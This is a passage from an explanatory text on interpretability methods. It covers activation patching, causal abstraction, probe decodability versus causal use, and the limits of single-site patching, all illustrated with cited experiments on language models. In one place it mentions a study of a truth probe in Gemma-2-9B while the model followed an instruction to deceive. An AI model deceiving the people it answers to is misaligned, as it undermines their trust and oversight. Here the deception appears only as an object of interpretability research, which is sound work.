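The researchers found all three kinds of lookup across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-2B, with 20 groups in the list, position alone determined the answer near the two ends. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the model relied more on names and pointers. Earlier experiments had supported position alone, but this was misleading because they used only two or three groups.

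"Pie" is ambiguous in this design because it is also the donor's finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore made a second set of donors whose answers, such as "cod", did not occur in the base prompt. At the layer where patches had produced answers like "pie", they did not produce answers like "cod". A pointer can't retrieve a word that isn't in the prompt, whereas a finished answer would still have produced "cod". One layer later, the patch did produce the donor's answer, which shows that the model can output words missing from its prompt and that by then it had retrieved the word itself.

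### Writing the hypothesis as a causal model

With more variables, it becomes harder to work out by hand what each hypothesis predicts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general method. They call a patch from a real donor run an interchange intervention, and they use it to compare a network with a much simpler algorithm:

1. Write the hypothesis as a small causal model, meaning a set of variables and a rule for computing each one. For the table task, language = identify(passage) and answer = table[language].
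2. Align each variable with part of the network. For example, "language" might correspond to the residual stream at the final position after layer 39.
3. In the causal model, run the base prompt but give "language" the value it has in the donor prompt. The model predicts "2".
4. Make the corresponding patch in the network and check whether it also answers "2".

If the algorithm and the network agree under every such intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. It leaves out detail but correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Prakash and colleagues wrote such a causal model for their stories about bottles and cups, and it predicted the change to "beer" they observed.

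In practice the agreement is partial, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy. For a set of base and donor pairs,

accuracy = (pairs where the patched network gives the predicted answer) / (all pairs)

An activation can have a separate score for each hypothesis. If 44 of 100 patches produce "2" and 10 produce "4", the activation scores 0.44 as "language" and 0.10 as "answer".

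Geiger and colleagues work through a case in which both prompts have the same answer. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The hypothesised algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. The researchers built a small network by hand, in which four neurons handle the first pair and four handle the second, and patched the second group:

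| | First pair matches | Second pair matches | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: pentagon, pentagon; triangle, square | Yes | No | False |
| Donor: square, pentagon; triangle, triangle | No | Yes | False |
| Base with the second group of neurons from the donor | Yes | Yes | True |

The patched network answered "true", as the algorithm predicts, whereas copying the donor's output would have left the answer at "false". Three shapes give only 81 possible inputs, so the researchers could check every combination, and the network's output matched the algorithm's prediction each time.

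Language models score lower. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested whether models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The sum 17 + 25 requires a carry and 30 + 47 does not, so replacing the carry value in the first sum with the one from the second should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best method reached an accuracy of 65% in Llama-3.1-8B and 44% in Gemma-2-2B. On multiple-choice science questions, the benchmark tested the position of the right option separately from its letter, and the best scores were 84% to 88% for the position and 99% to 100% for the letter. The low score for the carry could mean that these models add in some other way, or that the search missed the relevant activations.

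A high score can also be misleading. If half the donors in the table task had Spanish passages too, the causal model would predict no change for those pairs, and a patch that did nothing would score 50%. The score should therefore come from pairs for which the hypotheses make different predictions. Some methods in the benchmark also learn which directions of an activation to patch, and they can find a direction that changes the answer by a route the network doesn't normally use.

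An older measure, the indirect effect, is how much an output changes when a researcher sets an internal variable to another value. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) organises much of the field around this measure. Causal abstraction also predicts what the output should change to.

A causal model can also combine several mechanisms. For the lists of 20 groups, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a model that adds a broad peak around the moved position to sharp peaks for the name and the pointer. Its predictions of Gemma-2-2B's answers scored 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A model with a single sharp peak at the position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all 20 answers as equally likely.

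### Five tasks over one context

Mazaheri's experiment applies the crossed design to a real passage and table. The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers. One of the prompts contains a table (Finnish = W, Japanese = K, Swedish = V, Turkish = Z) and three sentences of Japanese, followed by one of five instructions:

| Version | Instruction | Correct answer | Needs the passage's language? |
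|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Continue the passage | The next sentence | Yes, but without naming it |
| Report | Name the language | Japanese | Yes |
| Flexible | Give the symbol for the passage's language | K | Yes |
| Control | Does the passage contain a question mark? | No | No |
| Supplied | Treat the language as Swedish and give its symbol | V | No |

Every version of the prompt includes the table, even where the task doesn't need it. In a test that included the label in only some versions, the measured effect was 26% larger, only because the word "Japanese" was in one prompt and missing from the other.

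Mazaheri first used the Jacobian lens to measure how visible the language was at the final position, averaging its percentile rank in the vocabulary over layers 24 to 59. The average was 0.089 higher in the flexible version than in the control, although the model answered 94% of both correctly. It was also 0.050 higher in the flexible version than in the supplied version, which uses the table but doesn't require the model to identify the language, and this difference was positive in all four models tested. In Anthropic's experiments with Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, "Spanish" was about equally visible whatever the task.

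Mazaheri also trained a single linear probe on four of the versions together and tested it on new passages in 20 languages. The probe identified the language 57.5% of the time in the control version and 80.8% in the report version, while the same procedure with shuffled labels reached 9%. So the language was decodable even when the task did not require it. Demand increased decodability somewhat, but it mainly changed whether the language was in a form the lens could read.

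Information about the language could be present at the final position all along, with a gate that makes it readable when the task requires it, or attention could bring it there when it is needed. To distinguish these explanations, Mazaheri patched activations at the final position from a donor with another language and measured how far that language rose in the lens.

### Patch depth and readout depth

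A patching experiment involves two layers, the one where the researcher makes the patch and the one where they read the result. If they read every patch at the same late layer, the effect of an early patch has to persist through more layers than the effect of a later one.

Suppose each layer removes 10% of what a patch inserted, and the researcher measures what remains at layer 60. A patch at layer 20 passes through 40 layers, so 0.9^40, or 1.5%, remains. A patch at layer 50 passes through only 10, so 0.9^10, or 35%, remains. The later patch appears 24 times as strong even though both inserted the same amount. Someone reading a graph of these results would think the information arrives around layer 50, although it was already present at layer 20.

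Reading each patch's effect a small, fixed number of layers later avoids this and shows what the patch inserted. Keeping the readout at one late layer instead measures how much of the insertion lasts. Mazaheri initially mixed the two and found an onset that wasn't real.

### Attention gathers the language in the middle layers

With readouts three to five layers after each patch, the effect was concentrated in a band around layer 39, where the donor's language typically rose in the ranking by a factor of about 80. On a logarithmic scale, this was 25 to 38 times the largest effect at any layer below the band, depending on how Mazaheri paired bases with donors. Allowing for sampling error, the ratio was at least 17. Small but consistent effects appeared as early as layers 18 and 21.

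Patching only the attention output at layer 39 had 85% of the effect of patching the whole residual stream. Patching the MLP output there had a negative effect, and no MLP in the band made a positive contribution. In the control version, the attention output at layer 39 moved about a sixteenth as much, and the peak was 4 times the largest earlier effect, compared with 30 times in the flexible version with the same donor pairing. The passage is in the same place in both versions, so the band can't be a by-product of the prompt's layout.

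This is good evidence that attention delivers the language in a usable form when the task requires it. It doesn't prove that the language was absent from the final position in earlier layers, because a patch could miss an encoding that the lens can't read. Mazaheri also didn't find the source. Patching the end of the passage had almost no effect, perhaps because the whole passage indicates its language. There could still be a gate on the attention connection itself. In a second task, tracking objects as they swapped places, attention again moved the relevant value, but the transfer was split between layers 39 and 48.

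Some of these results depend heavily on the metric. Qwen's vocabulary has 248,320 tokens, so the percentile ranks of the 1st and the 25th word differ by only 0.0001. In one control prompt, the correct language had a percentile rank of 0.9953 even though 1,154 words ranked above it. Measured by percentile, the peak at layer 39 was only 1.1 to 2.7 times the largest earlier effect, and the difference was within the margin of error. The logarithm of the rank and a comparison of log-probabilities both resolve differences near the top of the list, and both showed the band clearly. Using the table without having to identify the language raised the language's visibility by percentile rank but lowered it by log-probability.

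The results also depend on the choice of donors. In the object-tracking task, Mazaheri tested 42 components with four different pairings of bases and donors. Between 15 and 23 components had a significant effect in each pairing, but only 14 did in all four. Most of the components whose results varied between pairings were single attention heads, so a claim about one head needs evidence from more than one pairing.

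### The edges of the band

The crossed answers show whether the model used the inserted language. Each donor had a different language and its own table, and Mazaheri patched the last 12 tokens of the prompt. The excess is the share of answers that apply the base table to the donor's language, minus the average share of the other wrong answers:

| Patched layer | Excess over three donor pairings, in percentage points | Share of answers that stayed correct for the base prompt |
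|---|---|---|
| 24–33 | No clear effect | 91–93% |
| 36 | 7 to 11 | 81% |
| 39 | 30 to 40 | 55% |
| 42 | 32 to 38 | 53% |
| 45 | 23 to 34 | 45% |
| 48–57 | 14 to 32 | 17–21% |

Mazaheri attributes the lower edge to whether a patch's effect survives until the readout. When the readout was fixed at layers 46 to 51, none of the effect remained from a patch at layer 33, about half remained from one at layer 36, and the effect levelled off from layer 39. Mazaheri thinks later layers most likely read the unaltered passage again and restore the original language. But a patch at layer 33 also had no clear effect just a few layers later, so there may have been little in a readable form to survive. Blocking access to the passage after an early patch would help decide between these explanations, but Mazaheri didn't run that test.

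Patches at the upper edge replace so much of the late computation that the results are hard to interpret. From about layer 48, the other wrong answers became nearly as common as chance would predict, which indicates damage. Late patches also seem to move finished answers from the donor. In 8 of 60 pairs, the predicted symbol was also the donor's correct answer. Leaving those pairs out barely changed the rate at layer 39 (from 43% to 44%) but lowered it at layer 57 from 37% to 29%.

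A perfect swap would lower the share of unchanged answers to zero, yet Mazaheri treats a low share as a warning sign. In a second model, Gemma-4-31B, the excess was 11 to 17 points at layer 37 of 62, about the same relative depth as the band in Qwen, and about three quarters of the answers were unchanged. At layer 40 the excess jumped to between 55 and 65 points, and only 9% to 15% of the answers were unchanged. Those figures leave only about 10% for each of the two other wrong answers, so most patched runs gave the answer that requires the base table. Mazaheri interprets the layer 40 result as wholesale copying of the donor's computation, but it looks more like a successful swap than damage or a copied answer. The upper edge may therefore be less sharp than the criterion suggests.

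### A new reading without a new answer

Three patches at layer 39 of Qwen raised the donor's language in the lens by nearly the same amount but had very different effects on the answer. The table gives the rise in powers of ten and the change in the logit margin of the predicted answer over the other wrong ones:

| Patched part | Rise of the donor's language | Change in margin | Pairs whose answer changed as predicted |
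|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 1.83 | 2.56 | 29 of 80 |
| Attention output | 1.68 | 0.44 | 1 of 80 |
| One attention head | 1.63 | 0.35 | 0 of 80 |

So the size of a change in the lens poorly predicts its effect on the answer. Even patching all 14 attention and MLP outputs tested in layers 36 to 42 together produced an excess of only 2.5 points, compared with 42.5 for patching the residual stream after layer 42. The stream contains everything the earlier layers have accumulated, while outputs patched as a group may be inconsistent with the rest of the run.

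Removal tests support the same conclusion. Replacing the stream at layer 39 with its average lowered accuracy by 60 points when the model had to name the language and by 12 points when it had to use the table, but did not lower it in the control version. Replacing only the attention output with its average lowered accuracy by 2 points in each of the first two versions, which is within the margin of error. Mazaheri describes the gathering as necessary but not sufficient, though these figures mainly support the claim that the accumulated stream is necessary.

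The donor's language accounts for part of the stream's effect. Removing that language's lens vector from the patched activation eliminated 19% to 46% of the predicted answers, depending on the layer and the pairing. Removing an equally large component in a random direction had almost no effect.

### Donors with the same rule but different words

Another control tests whether a patch transfers an abstract rule or the particular words in the donor prompt. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) applied it to patterns of arbitrary words. The third word repeats the first under the rule ABA, as in "lamp river lamp", and the second under ABB. The model sees some examples and completes a new pattern.

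Earlier research found three groups of heads for this task. Abstraction heads turn words into variables like A and B, induction heads continue the pattern of variables, and retrieval heads fetch the word that the predicted variable stands for. With one ABA example, Gemma 2-2B was right 17% of the time. When Wessel patched in all three groups of heads from a run with ten examples, accuracy rose to 88%. But the donor and base prompts shared words, so the patch could have transferred the answer itself.

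Wessel then used donors that followed the same rule with entirely different words, and patched only the induction heads. The finished answer from such a donor would be wrong in the base prompt. A separate control patched random heads from outside the circuit. These are the accuracies for ABA with one example:

| Model | No patch | Induction heads, same words | Induction heads, different words | Random heads |
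|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 30.0% |

In Llama, changing the words made no difference, so the induction heads carry the rule in a form that doesn't depend on the specific words. In Gemma and Qwen, the different-word donors produced 69% and 52% of the improvement, respectively, and the rest presumably came from information about specific words. Random heads helped little or made things worse, so the effect requires these particular heads.

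Wessel didn't report the different-word control for all three groups together, so the 88% may include some transfer of answers. Patching only Gemma's retrieval heads, which fetch the word, already raised accuracy to 67%. Wessel argues that transferring only the answer would have produced 99%, the model's accuracy with ten examples. But an incomplete transfer could also fall short of 99%, so the different-word donors are better evidence.

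Another test showed that the stages depend on one another. Wessel averaged the outputs of the important heads over many ABA prompts and added the result, scaled up, to prompts with no examples. Accuracy rose from 1% to 86%. It reached only 13% with the retrieval heads removed, but 65% with the induction heads removed. The added vector can therefore replace much of what the induction heads do, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to turn the rule into a word. This is serial composition, which a patch to the final answer would not have revealed.

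### From outcome to conclusion

The table uses the Spanish base prompt and the French donor again. The base table is the longer version, and French is in the third row of the donor table. The conclusions depend on the result holding for several languages, pairings and metrics.

| Outcome of the patch | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The answer stays "7" | This activation didn't determine the answer by itself. The language may still be present, and later layers may have restored "Spanish" from the passage. |
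| "4" | The activation carried the finished answer, or something that leads to it without the base table. |
| "2", much more often than the other wrong answers | The activation carried the donor's language or something equivalent, and later steps combined it with the base table. |
| "2", about as often as the other wrong answers | The patch caused damage, and the result supports none of the mechanisms. |
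| "5", the entry in the third row | The activation carried the position of the row. |
| "2" after a patch to the attention output alone | Attention supplied the language at this position, and the model used it. Whether the language was already identified at the source requires a patch there. |
| "2" from French donors whose passages and tables share no words with one another | The effect depends on the language and not on particular words in the donor prompt. |
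| "French" becomes readable, but the answer stays "7" | The patch moved readable information. There is no evidence that the answer depends on it. |
| "French" is readable soon after an early patch but not in late layers | The patch inserted the language, but it didn't last. |

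## Information that is present but not used

Information can be readable in a model's activations without affecting its output. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a Spanish passage, for example, "Spanish" was readable in its activations but had no effect on the text it wrote. A successful probe for "Spanish" would therefore not have helped explain how the model was writing.

When a probe performs well, researchers usually say that the model has learned information relevant to the property, according to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method. From there, it is easy to conclude that the model uses the information. Some philosophers include use in the meaning of "represent". *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criterion, under which an activation represents something only if the system uses the information to perform its task.

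### From reading a value to using it

Take the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and suppose that a probe reads 21 from the activations at one position. To conclude that the model computes with 21, a researcher needs four premises:

| Premise | How it can be false |
|---|---|
| The activation contains 21, and not just 4 and 17 | The probe adds the two numbers itself |
| The network formed 21 because the task needs it | 21 was readable before training, or comes with the encoding of the input |
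| Later components read 21 from this position | They read something else there, or read 21 from another position |
| What they read works as 21 in producing the answer | The component matters for another reason, such as keeping track of the prompt's format |

A linear regression probe can do the addition itself because it computes a weighted sum. If the activation holds 4 and 17 separately, the probe can output 21 even though no part of the network has added them. *Copied, Mixed or Computed* (Shalev Merin, 2026) tested whether activations normally contain the inputs to such a sum. The experiment used sets of ten word problems that were identical except for one digit, so any difference in a later activation had to come from that digit. At the last token of the prompt, a probe trained on these differences identified the digit about 80% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. In one model,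 even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence was clearly detectable there. A probe for a computed value may therefore be combining copies of the inputs. To correct for this, Shalev Merin trained the same probe on the input digits alone and counted only the accuracy above that level.

A value can also be readable when the task doesn't require it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained older networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help, yet probes recovered the tense of new sentences 78% to 83% of the time, about as often as from networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from pretrained word embeddings. When networks started from random embeddings instead, probe accuracy was only 60% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

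### Extracting a digit

Darade and Thorat chose a task with a known formula, so that they could write down the candidate intermediate values in advance. The model receives a number N, a base B and a position D. It has to give the digit at that position when N is written in base B, counting from 0 on the right:

digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. With N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, B^D is 16. 255/16 is about 15.94, which rounds down to 15, and 15 mod 16 is 15. The model writes every digit as two decimal characters, so the answer is "15". For D = 2 the answer is "00", because 255 has only two digits in base 16.

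Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers from scratch on this task. The models averaged 99.83% accuracy on numbers and bases held out from training.

Linear probes found every stage of the formula in a plausible place. At the position of D, they predicted B^D with an R² of 1.00 at the start of the network and the quotient with an R² of 0.96 in layer 2, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. They predicted the final digit with an R² of 0.94 late in the network, at the output. A regression on the raw values of N, B and D reached only 0.50 for the quotient, so a simple correlation with the inputs doesn't fully explain the probes' accuracy. These results alone would suggest that the model computes a power, divides by it and takes a remainder.

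But the quotient was already readable in the same networks before any training, in some places almost as well as afterwards. Random weights still mix the inputs in many nonlinear ways, and a weighted sum of enough of these mixtures can approximate a quotient. Training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained R² and a perfect R² for the quotient, compared with 98% for B^D. A high R² for the quotient is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to compute it.

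Darade and Thorat next used attention knockout to block the connection from the position of D to the output. Blocking it in layers 2 to 9 left accuracy at 91%, but also blocking it in layer 1 lowered accuracy to 35%. Most of the information the output uses from that position therefore arrives very early. The timing doesn't show what that information is, because the quotient is readable early too.

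To find out, they patched the keys and values that the output reads from the position of D, in every layer, and left the rest of the run alone. Each donor differed from the base prompt in only one of the three numbers. Suppose that the base prompt is 255, 16, 1. The examples in this table are illustrations, and the last column gives the measured results:

| What differs | Example donor (N, B, D) | Answer if the route carried the rounded quotient | Measured result |
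|---|---|---|---|
| N | 100, 16, 1 | 06 | Original answer in 100% of cases |
| B | 255, 10, 1 | 09 | Original answer in 100% of cases |
| D | 255, 16, 2 | 00 | Donor's answer in 99.84% of cases |

In the second row, the donor's quotient rounds down to 25 and the output still has the original base, so it would compute 25 mod 16 = 9. Neither this change nor the one in the first row ever occurred. Changing N is the cleanest test because, with the same base and position, a different digit always means a different quotient. The route carries D, or something that depends only on D, although a probe at the same position can read a quantity that depends on all three numbers.

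The quotient might still form elsewhere in the prompt and reach the output by another path. Darade and Thorat looked for such a path by working backwards from the output and keeping only the attention connections whose removal hurt accuracy. The resulting circuits used 28% of the possible connections between positions and still got 93.4% of answers right. In all three models, N, B and D reached the output along mostly separate paths and came together only there. Darade and Thorat repeated the search with stricter and looser thresholds and found no stable connection that combined the three numbers earlier.

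The experiment shows only that this route does not carry the quotient to later components, which is enough to invalidate the inference from the probe. The model may still use a quotient, because Darade and Thorat did not analyze the computation at the output, which could divide N by B^D after the three numbers arrive. They suggest that this might also explain the misleading probe results. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so the computation that combines the numbers at the output may also run at the position of D, where nothing uses the result.

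### Used at one position and idle at another

Whether a model appears to use a value can depend on where the researcher looks. Shalev Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country in which a given city lies, without naming the country. Replacing the whole activation at the city's last token with one for a city in another country changed the answer to that country's capital in 82% to 84% of cases. Replacing only the directions that encode the country did so in 79%.

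At the last token of the prompt, a simple classifier identified the country 92% to 100% of the time from layer 12 onwards. But replacing the whole activation at that token had no effect on the answer in any tested layer up to layer 20. A researcher who probed only the last token, as many do, would have found the country where the model wasn't using it.

Information at a position can also affect the output when a probe cannot decode it accurately. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a transformer that counts the shapes in an image. In the middle layers, probes could not decode the total accurately at the positions of individual shapes, yet patching one of those positions from an image with two shapes could change the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes decoded the total at those positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching them did not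 change the answer because few or no attention steps remained to move information out of them.

Ordinary probes can also miss information that is present. Shalev Merin's probe, which was given one prompt at a time, identified the copied digit only 12% to 27% of the time (guessing would give 10%), although the digit was demonstrably there. Training on 45,000 questions raised the best result to 52%.

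### Matching brackets

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studies small transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. The models learned to continue sequences such as "( [ { } ] )", in which brackets close in the reverse of the order in which they open. After "( [ {", the depth is 3 because three brackets are open, and the top of the stack is "{", the most recently opened bracket that hasn't closed. The distance between two brackets is how far apart they are in the tree formed by the nesting. A model needs only the top of the stack to choose the right type of closing bracket.

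All three quantities were readable to some degree, but interventions on them had very different effects. The table gives the change in accuracy on brackets whose partner is at least ten positions away:

| Quantity | Success of the probe | Intervention | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Correlation of 0.67 | Remove its directions from the residual stream | None on the harder versions of the task |
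| Distance | Correlation of 0.35 | Remove two of its directions from the stream | None (two random directions: −20 points) |
| Top of the stack | 100% accuracy | Block attention to that bracket | −97 points (a random connection: −1 point) |

The models clearly depend on attention reaching the right bracket, but it is much less certain that they don't use depth or distance. The distance probe's predictions were worse than a constant guess, so its directions may have little to do with distance.

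The rows are also hard to compare because Sharma and colleagues deleted directions for depth and distance but blocked attention for the top of the stack. When they instead deleted the direction for the top of the stack from the residual stream, the effect was far smaller than the 97 points from blocking attention. The test that made depth and distance look unused therefore also made a value the models certainly need look much less important. The deletions may come too late, because the probes were trained on the output of the last layer, after the attention that finds the bracket has run.

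An experiment in the paper's appendix supports this suspicion. Removing probe-aligned directions from the queries and keys instead reduced the attention weight on the correct bracket by 78 to 89 percentage points, so these directions seem to help attention find its target. The study shows that the model can do without them in the residual stream once attention has found its target, but not that the model never uses them.

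### Heads that matter but don't carry the operation

A component can pass an ablation test and still not do what its probe suggests. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) ran four tests on attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

One example is a first-layer head in Qwen2.5-7B, studied on questions asking for the time some hours before or after a given time. Ablating a group of five heads that included it made the correct answer about 6.5 times less likely, and did much less damage on the other kinds of prompt. A classifier could read the type of task from the selected heads. Quirke also ablated the first-layer head alone, then restored its normal output only at the prompt's tokens. This repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% when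 the output was restored only where the model produces the answer.

Patching this head's output from an "after" question into a "before" question transferred general information about the donor prompt, rather than a specific signal to add or subtract. The patch made the donor's answer 3.3 times as likely, but in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, it made the donor's answer 3.8 times as likely. Other candidate answers also became more likely, including ones in an impossible format. It is plausible that a head so early in the network would carry such general information.

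Quirke reports the same result for eight heads or groups of heads for which restoration at the prompt's tokens repaired at least 80% of the damage. None transferred the operation cleanly. Some patches did nothing, some moved the answer the wrong way, and some did no better than their controls. These heads matter, and the task is readable at the selected sites, but their contribution doesn't work as a reusable instruction such as "add".

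These failures are stronger evidence if the method could have detected a success, which Quirke checked in two ways. Adding a known task vector to a prompt that left the task open raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80%, but the same vector never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite. In a two-layer transformer trained on addition and subtraction, a patch did override the instruction in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best random control. This worked in only one of three training runs, because the other two did not form a compact representation of the operation. The main experiment required an attention head in a large model to override an explicit instruction, and neither check tested that. Quirke also ran the full set of transfer tests on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The results show that the first three kinds of evidence don't guarantee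 the fourth, but a portable "add" could exist in components that Quirke did not test.

### The case for probes

Probes are still useful because they need only saved activations, so a researcher can search every layer and position before running any interventions. Barez and colleagues recommend them mainly for generating hypotheses to test with causal methods. Darade and Thorat also defend this use, since they used their own probes to develop the staged account that they could then reject with the patching experiment.

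An intervention can also fail to detect information that the model uses. Suppose an activation stores a value *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, *y*). If the next layer reads the second number, the deletion has no effect, even though the model depends entirely on *y*.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small transformers and other sequence models on tasks such as reporting whether the string so far contains an odd number of 1s. Jiang then deleted the direction that a probe had found and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was normally as accurate as the old one, so the deletion hadn't removed the value. A more thorough method keeps deleting directions and training new probes until no linear probe beats chance or a limit is reached.

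On two of the tasks, deleting a single direction had reduced the models' accuracy above chance by at most 5%. The longer procedure reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting equally many random directions lowered it by at most 4%. Most of the models' performance on the tasks therefore depended on values that had seemed unused. The procedure is imprecise, since it often removed about 100 of the 128 available directions, and it can still miss a value stored nonlinearly.

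Jiang also studied bracket sequences, but with models that had to report the depth. Removing 32 directions that encoded depth reduced the transformer's above-chance accuracy by 83%, compared with 4% for random directions. Sharma and colleagues' models had to name the next bracket, a task for which depth is less necessary. Whether a network uses a readable quantity depends on the task as well as the network.

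The probe may also have found the wrong direction. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B while the model judged factual statements under an instruction to deceive. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into many features of which only a few are active at once. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features that were on both lists reversed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that were only on the probe's list reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. When the researchers ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, shared features reversed 12% of the answers and probe-only features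 9%. A probe can thus be partly right, with some of its features driving the answer and most having little effect on it.

*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, amplifies a feature instead of removing it, because several features can carry the same information. This can reveal an influence that ablation misses, but the feature may not have that influence in a normal run.

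These objections apply most strongly to the bracket study, because its claims about depth and distance depend on deleting directions identified with a probe. They apply much less to the digit experiment, because Darade and Thorat replaced everything that could reach the output from the position of D, so they didn't have to guess which direction held the quotient. The same is true of Shalev Merin's test at the last token, which replaced the entire activation.

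### What each kind of evidence establishes

Decodability means that a particular kind of probe can recover a value from a particular activation. If the probe also clearly outperforms one trained on the inputs alone, and outperforms one trained on an untrained network's activations, there is some reason to think the network learned to form the value. The value may be present even if a probe fails to recover it.

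If an intervention disrupts a behaviour, the behaviour depends on something the intervention removed, but not necessarily on the value the researcher meant to remove. If the behaviour survives, researchers should train a new probe to confirm that the value is gone before concluding that the behaviour doesn't need it.

Restoring a missing contribution shows at which layers or positions it is enough to repair the behaviour. Part of the result can be true by construction. Putting a head's own output back at every position undoes the ablation, so Quirke's test is informative only because it restores some positions and not others. In the bracket models, restoring the activation at the closing bracket after the last attention layer recovered every answer, but Sharma and colleagues point out that nothing else could affect the output by then.

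Transfer shows that an activation has the predicted effect in a prompt with a different instruction. It is the strongest evidence of the four that the model computes with a value, provided that donors with the same operation or the same answer don't produce the same effect. A failed transfer is evidence that the model doesn't compute with the value only if the method has detected a comparable value in the same kind of component and against an equally explicit instruction.

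## What patching experiments cannot show

Even a well-designed patching experiment shows only how a model behaves after an intervention. Researchers usually want to know how it behaves in an ordinary run, which can be different. The effect of one component may depend on the state of another, other components may compensate for the change, or the patch may open a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The results may also fit more than one mechanism.

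### Effects that depend on another component

Patching one site at a time generally can't rule out that the effect of a patch depends on what happens at other sites. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) explain why in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*. For example, replacing the output of head B might change a logit difference by 0.5, but the effect might be different if an earlier head, A, also changed. A researcher describing the whole circuit might therefore be wrong to count B as contributing 0.5 logits.

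To see the problem, summarise the two heads' outputs as numbers *a* and *b*. Suppose that A feeds B so that b = 2a, and that an ordinary run has a = 1 and b = 2. When a researcher replaces A's output, B recomputes, so the state moves along the line b = 2a. When the researcher replaces B's output, A stays as it was, so the state moves along the line a = 1. Single-site patching never leaves these two lines. Now take the term

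g = (a − 1)(b − 2a)

| Intervention | *a* | *b* | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Replace A, let B recompute | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Replace B | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Replace both | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Replace A, hold B at its original output | 3 | 2 | −8 |

The term is zero everywhere on both lines. If a formula for the logit difference fits all the single-site results, then the same formula plus any multiple of *g* fits them equally well. The two formulas give different values only in the last two rows.

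Kadu and colleagues calculate how much single-site patching leaves undetermined if the logit difference is a cubic function of the sites' outputs. With two sites, such a function has 10 coefficients (for 1, *a*, *b*, *ab* and so on, up to *b*³). Along a line where only one site's output varies, it reduces to a cubic in a single variable, which has 4. The two sites' lines meet at the unaltered state, so together they fix 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 combinations of coefficients and leave 3, or 30%, undetermined. With five sites, single-site patching fixes only 16 of the 56 coefficients, leaving 71.4% undetermined.

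These percentages apply to idealised connections in which *b* depends linearly on *a*. If the connection is a normalisation, the simplest term that can go undetected has degree 5. If it is a softmax, no polynomial term can go completely undetected.

In trained models, B's responses scatter around any line, and single-site patching always provided some evidence about this kind of interaction in the 185 runs that Kadu and colleagues examined in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. But that evidence was weak. Each run involved two attention layers, and in 171 runs the mean square of *g* was more than ten times larger when the researchers patched both sites than when they patched one at a time. They chose this analysis after inspecting the data. It measures how easily an experiment could detect the interaction, not whether the models contain it.

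Comparisons like this also require patches of equal strength. In the first version, the single-site patches went up to 1.5 times the distance to the donor's activation, while the joint patches went no further than the donor's activation. Joint patching then seemed weaker for some interactions in 105 runs, but in only 9 after the researchers matched the strengths.

### The four-output test

Kadu and colleagues propose a direct test of whether B's effect carries over when A changes. It needs four outputs:

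| Run | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | Original |
| 2 | Original | Replaced |
| 3 | Replaced | Held at its original output |
| 4 | Replaced | Replaced |

contrast = (run 4 − run 3) − (run 2 − run 1)

The first bracket is B's effect when A has changed, and the second is B's effect when A is unaltered. The arithmetic is the same as in the two-site test for integration, but that test can show a false interaction when A affects the output only through B. Holding B fixed in run 3 prevents this, because in that case run 3 equals run 1 and run 4 equals run 2, so the contrast is zero.

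Kadu and colleagues say that an effect with a contrast of zero "transports", meaning that its size carries over to a new state. Other researchers use "transport" to mean moving information between positions.

They ran the test on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, with an S-inhibition head as A and a name mover as B. Changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. This figure averages over many replacement outputs, and the largest change within a run was typically 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met its criteria for a small contrast in all eight sentence templates.

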